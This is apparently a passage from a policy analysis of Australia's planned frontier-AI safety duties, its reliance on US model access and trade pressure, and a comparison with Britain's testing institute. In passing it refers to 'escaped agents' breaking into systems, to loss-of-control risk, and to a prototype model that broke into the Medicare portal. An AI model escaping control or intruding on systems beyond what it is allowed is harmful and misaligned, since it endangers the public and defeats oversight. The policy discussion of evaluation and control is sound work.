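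Accounts of the damage vary. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry says the order briefly left Australia without frontier capability. Head Topics reports that the administration partly reversed it after a couple of months. The academy's claim goes too far if the order covered only Anthropic's models, since other American companies also had advanced ones. In May, the government had told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and advised them to fix basic security first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

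Officials have since become more worried. Bradshaw called access to frontier models "a matter of urgency", and said her agency's access relied entirely on a digital connection with the United States. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI officer, said the military couldn't use technology based offshore "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Hosting the hardware in Australia solves only part of the problem. Amazon will run the government's A$2 billion top-secret computing platform, and Merchant notes that Washington could put legal pressure on an American company wherever its machines are.

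Companies can also restrict access for their own reasons. Anthropic first offered an early version of Mythos to the American government and a small group of mostly American firms, and gave Australian organisations access later. If computing power stays scarce, a developer may serve its largest markets first, whether or not Australia has safety rules.

American trade policy is another source of pressure. In 2025 the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, asked the White House to act against Australian rules that make platforms pay for news, according to B&T's *Big Tech Pressures Trump To Fight “Coercive & Discriminatory” Australian Media Laws*. The association said retaliation was sometimes a necessary negotiating tool, though it didn't explicitly ask for tariffs. International Business Times Australia's *Australia Faces US Trade Backlash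 As Tech Giants Push Trump For Retaliation* reports that another American trade group complained about Australia's sales tax on imported digital products.

The White House warned Australia about its social media algorithm rules in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*, reports that the White House grouped the fines with digital services taxes, which Washington treats as trade barriers.

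These complaints were about media, tax and online safety, so they are only indirect evidence of how Washington would respond to the six duties. But the duties would fall mostly on American companies, so a similar complaint is likely. Such pressure has not always worked. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill the day after the American ambassador attacked it, and by then the government had agreed to raise the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5 per cent of global revenue.

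Trump then threatened the investment itself, saying on 20 November that American companies that built data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026). He gave no details, and the tax may never be imposed. The head of the Australian Computer Society said "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was more relaxed, and responded to the threat by saying that companies wanted sites outside the United States as a backup.

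Australian business groups warn that safety rules will drive investment away, but Trump's threat had nothing to do with those rules, so relaxing them would not protect the country from it. Australia would also struggle to use data centres as leverage over a developer if Washington had already made them too expensive to build.

### Managed dependence

Merchant proposes that Australia accept its dependence on the United States and negotiate better terms. She thinks self-sufficiency is out of reach. The most detailed proposal for a government-owned AI industry would cost A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years, while one estimate puts the cost of frontier development at about US$500 billion. Even a country that built its own data centres would have to fill them with American-designed chips.

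She wants Australia to secure two things. Australians should have the same models Americans have, at the same time and without extra restrictions, and American companies should reliably provide computing power inside Australia for sensitive work. Australia would seek these through three sets of agreements:

- a treaty-like deal with Washington that exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models;
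- agreements with the main laboratories on early releases, fair prices and access for government;
- terms for cloud companies that exchange land, power and quick approvals for guaranteed computing capacity.

Merchant argues that Australia should make itself hard to replace by refining minerals that China dominates, such as gallium, hosting frontier training, and testing models for national security risks. Every new tie would give Washington more to lose by cutting Australia off. She doesn't want Australia to threaten to withhold anything, because she thinks a threat from a close ally would destroy the trust that makes Australia valuable.

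This account of Australia's weakness is realistic, but the June order is hard to reconcile with it. Australia already had the intelligence alliance, the submarine pact and Pine Gap, and none of them secured an exemption. Merchant would say this is why access needs a written agreement. But her own report describes the limits of such agreements. Britain signed a technology deal that Washington could suspend over unrelated trade disputes. She advises Australia to insist on a deal without that condition, but a president who wants leverage may refuse.

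Her plan also leaves little room for safety rules that would protect people elsewhere. It promises the United States that Australia will not use its legal powers over a training site against American interests. An Australian regulator would break that promise if it stopped a dangerous training run that Washington wanted to continue. Australia can also demand only so many concessions in return for approving a data centre, so demanding early access to models would limit the inspections it could demand.

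Access and safety do overlap in testing. Merchant recommends that the AI Safety Institute concentrate on classified tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, where Australia's intelligence links give it an advantage. A model that fails such a test endangers everyone. But the institute would then do little about loss of control, unless intelligence agencies counted it as a security threat.

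Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability* proposes instead using the same bargaining power to get developers that train in Australia to reserve some of their computing power for Australian researchers. Those researchers could build models for vital national purposes, perhaps with other democratic middle powers. The models would be behind the frontier, as Merchant points out, but a ministry that had lost access to Mythos would still prefer an older model to none. Having that fallback might also make Australia a little more willing to enforce its rules.

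### Britain's expertise and Australia's planned powers

Britain has gained influence over frontier companies by being good at testing their models. Its AI Security Institute has about £66 million (A$132 million) a year, by Merchant's figures. Australia's institute has A$7.5 million, about one-eighteenth as much. If each specialist costs A$300,000 a year, its entire budget would pay for 25 of them.

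Developers let British experts examine their models partly because the experts find faults the developers want to fix. This gives Britain a role in safety without a large market or a law, but a company can stop cooperating when the findings become inconvenient. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports the committee's view that the institute needs the backing of enforceable law and a separate regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of a legal right to examine models as one of ten gaps. The MPs want a regulator that could pause high-risk training, a power Australia hasn't proposed.

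Britain therefore lacks the legal powers that Australia is planning, but it has expertise that Australia is short of. The Australian committee's suggestion about the network of safety institutes would let the two countries help each other. If Australian law accepted British evaluations, a developer that refused to cooperate with one could face a penalty in Australia. Developers would need only one set of tests for both countries, which would keep costs down. Australia would still need its own experts to judge whether the British tests were good enough, but far fewer than it would need to repeat them.

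### Whom the duties would protect

The table gives a judgement on each duty, based on what the government has announced so far.

| Duty | Benefit to Australians | Benefit to people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Fewer break-ins by escaped agents | Large if developers tighten security where they train, but hard for Australia to check |
| Managing serious risks | Depends on the definition of "serious" | Large only if the definition counts harm abroad |
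| Independent evaluation | Earlier discovery of dangerous faults | Large if developers fix the model everywhere, none if they only keep it out of Australia |
| Incident notification | Faster response to attacks | Small unless Australia passes reports on |
| Published frameworks | Easier to hold companies to their promises | Small, because California already requires them |
| Responding to new standards | Rules that keep up with the technology | Depends on what the standards say |

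As announced, the duties would mainly protect Australians. Several repeat what frontier developers already have to do in California or will soon have to do in New York, so they would change little in the laboratories. For the same reason, they would impose little extra burden, and such a duty can pass the national test even when a small country gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

Notification is a good example of a rule that could help other countries more with almost no extra effort. If Australia had received a report in June and shared it, other governments could have checked their own systems for the same weakness. As described, the duty only requires notifying the Australian government.

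Independent evaluation could help people abroad the most, because a developer that fixed a fault for Australia would often fix it for India or Brazil too. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so an Australian law that took effect in 2027 could add outside scrutiny that American states don't yet require.

The timing of the evaluation matters a great deal. Evaluating only the models that companies release to Australian customers would have missed the prototype that broke into the Medicare portal.
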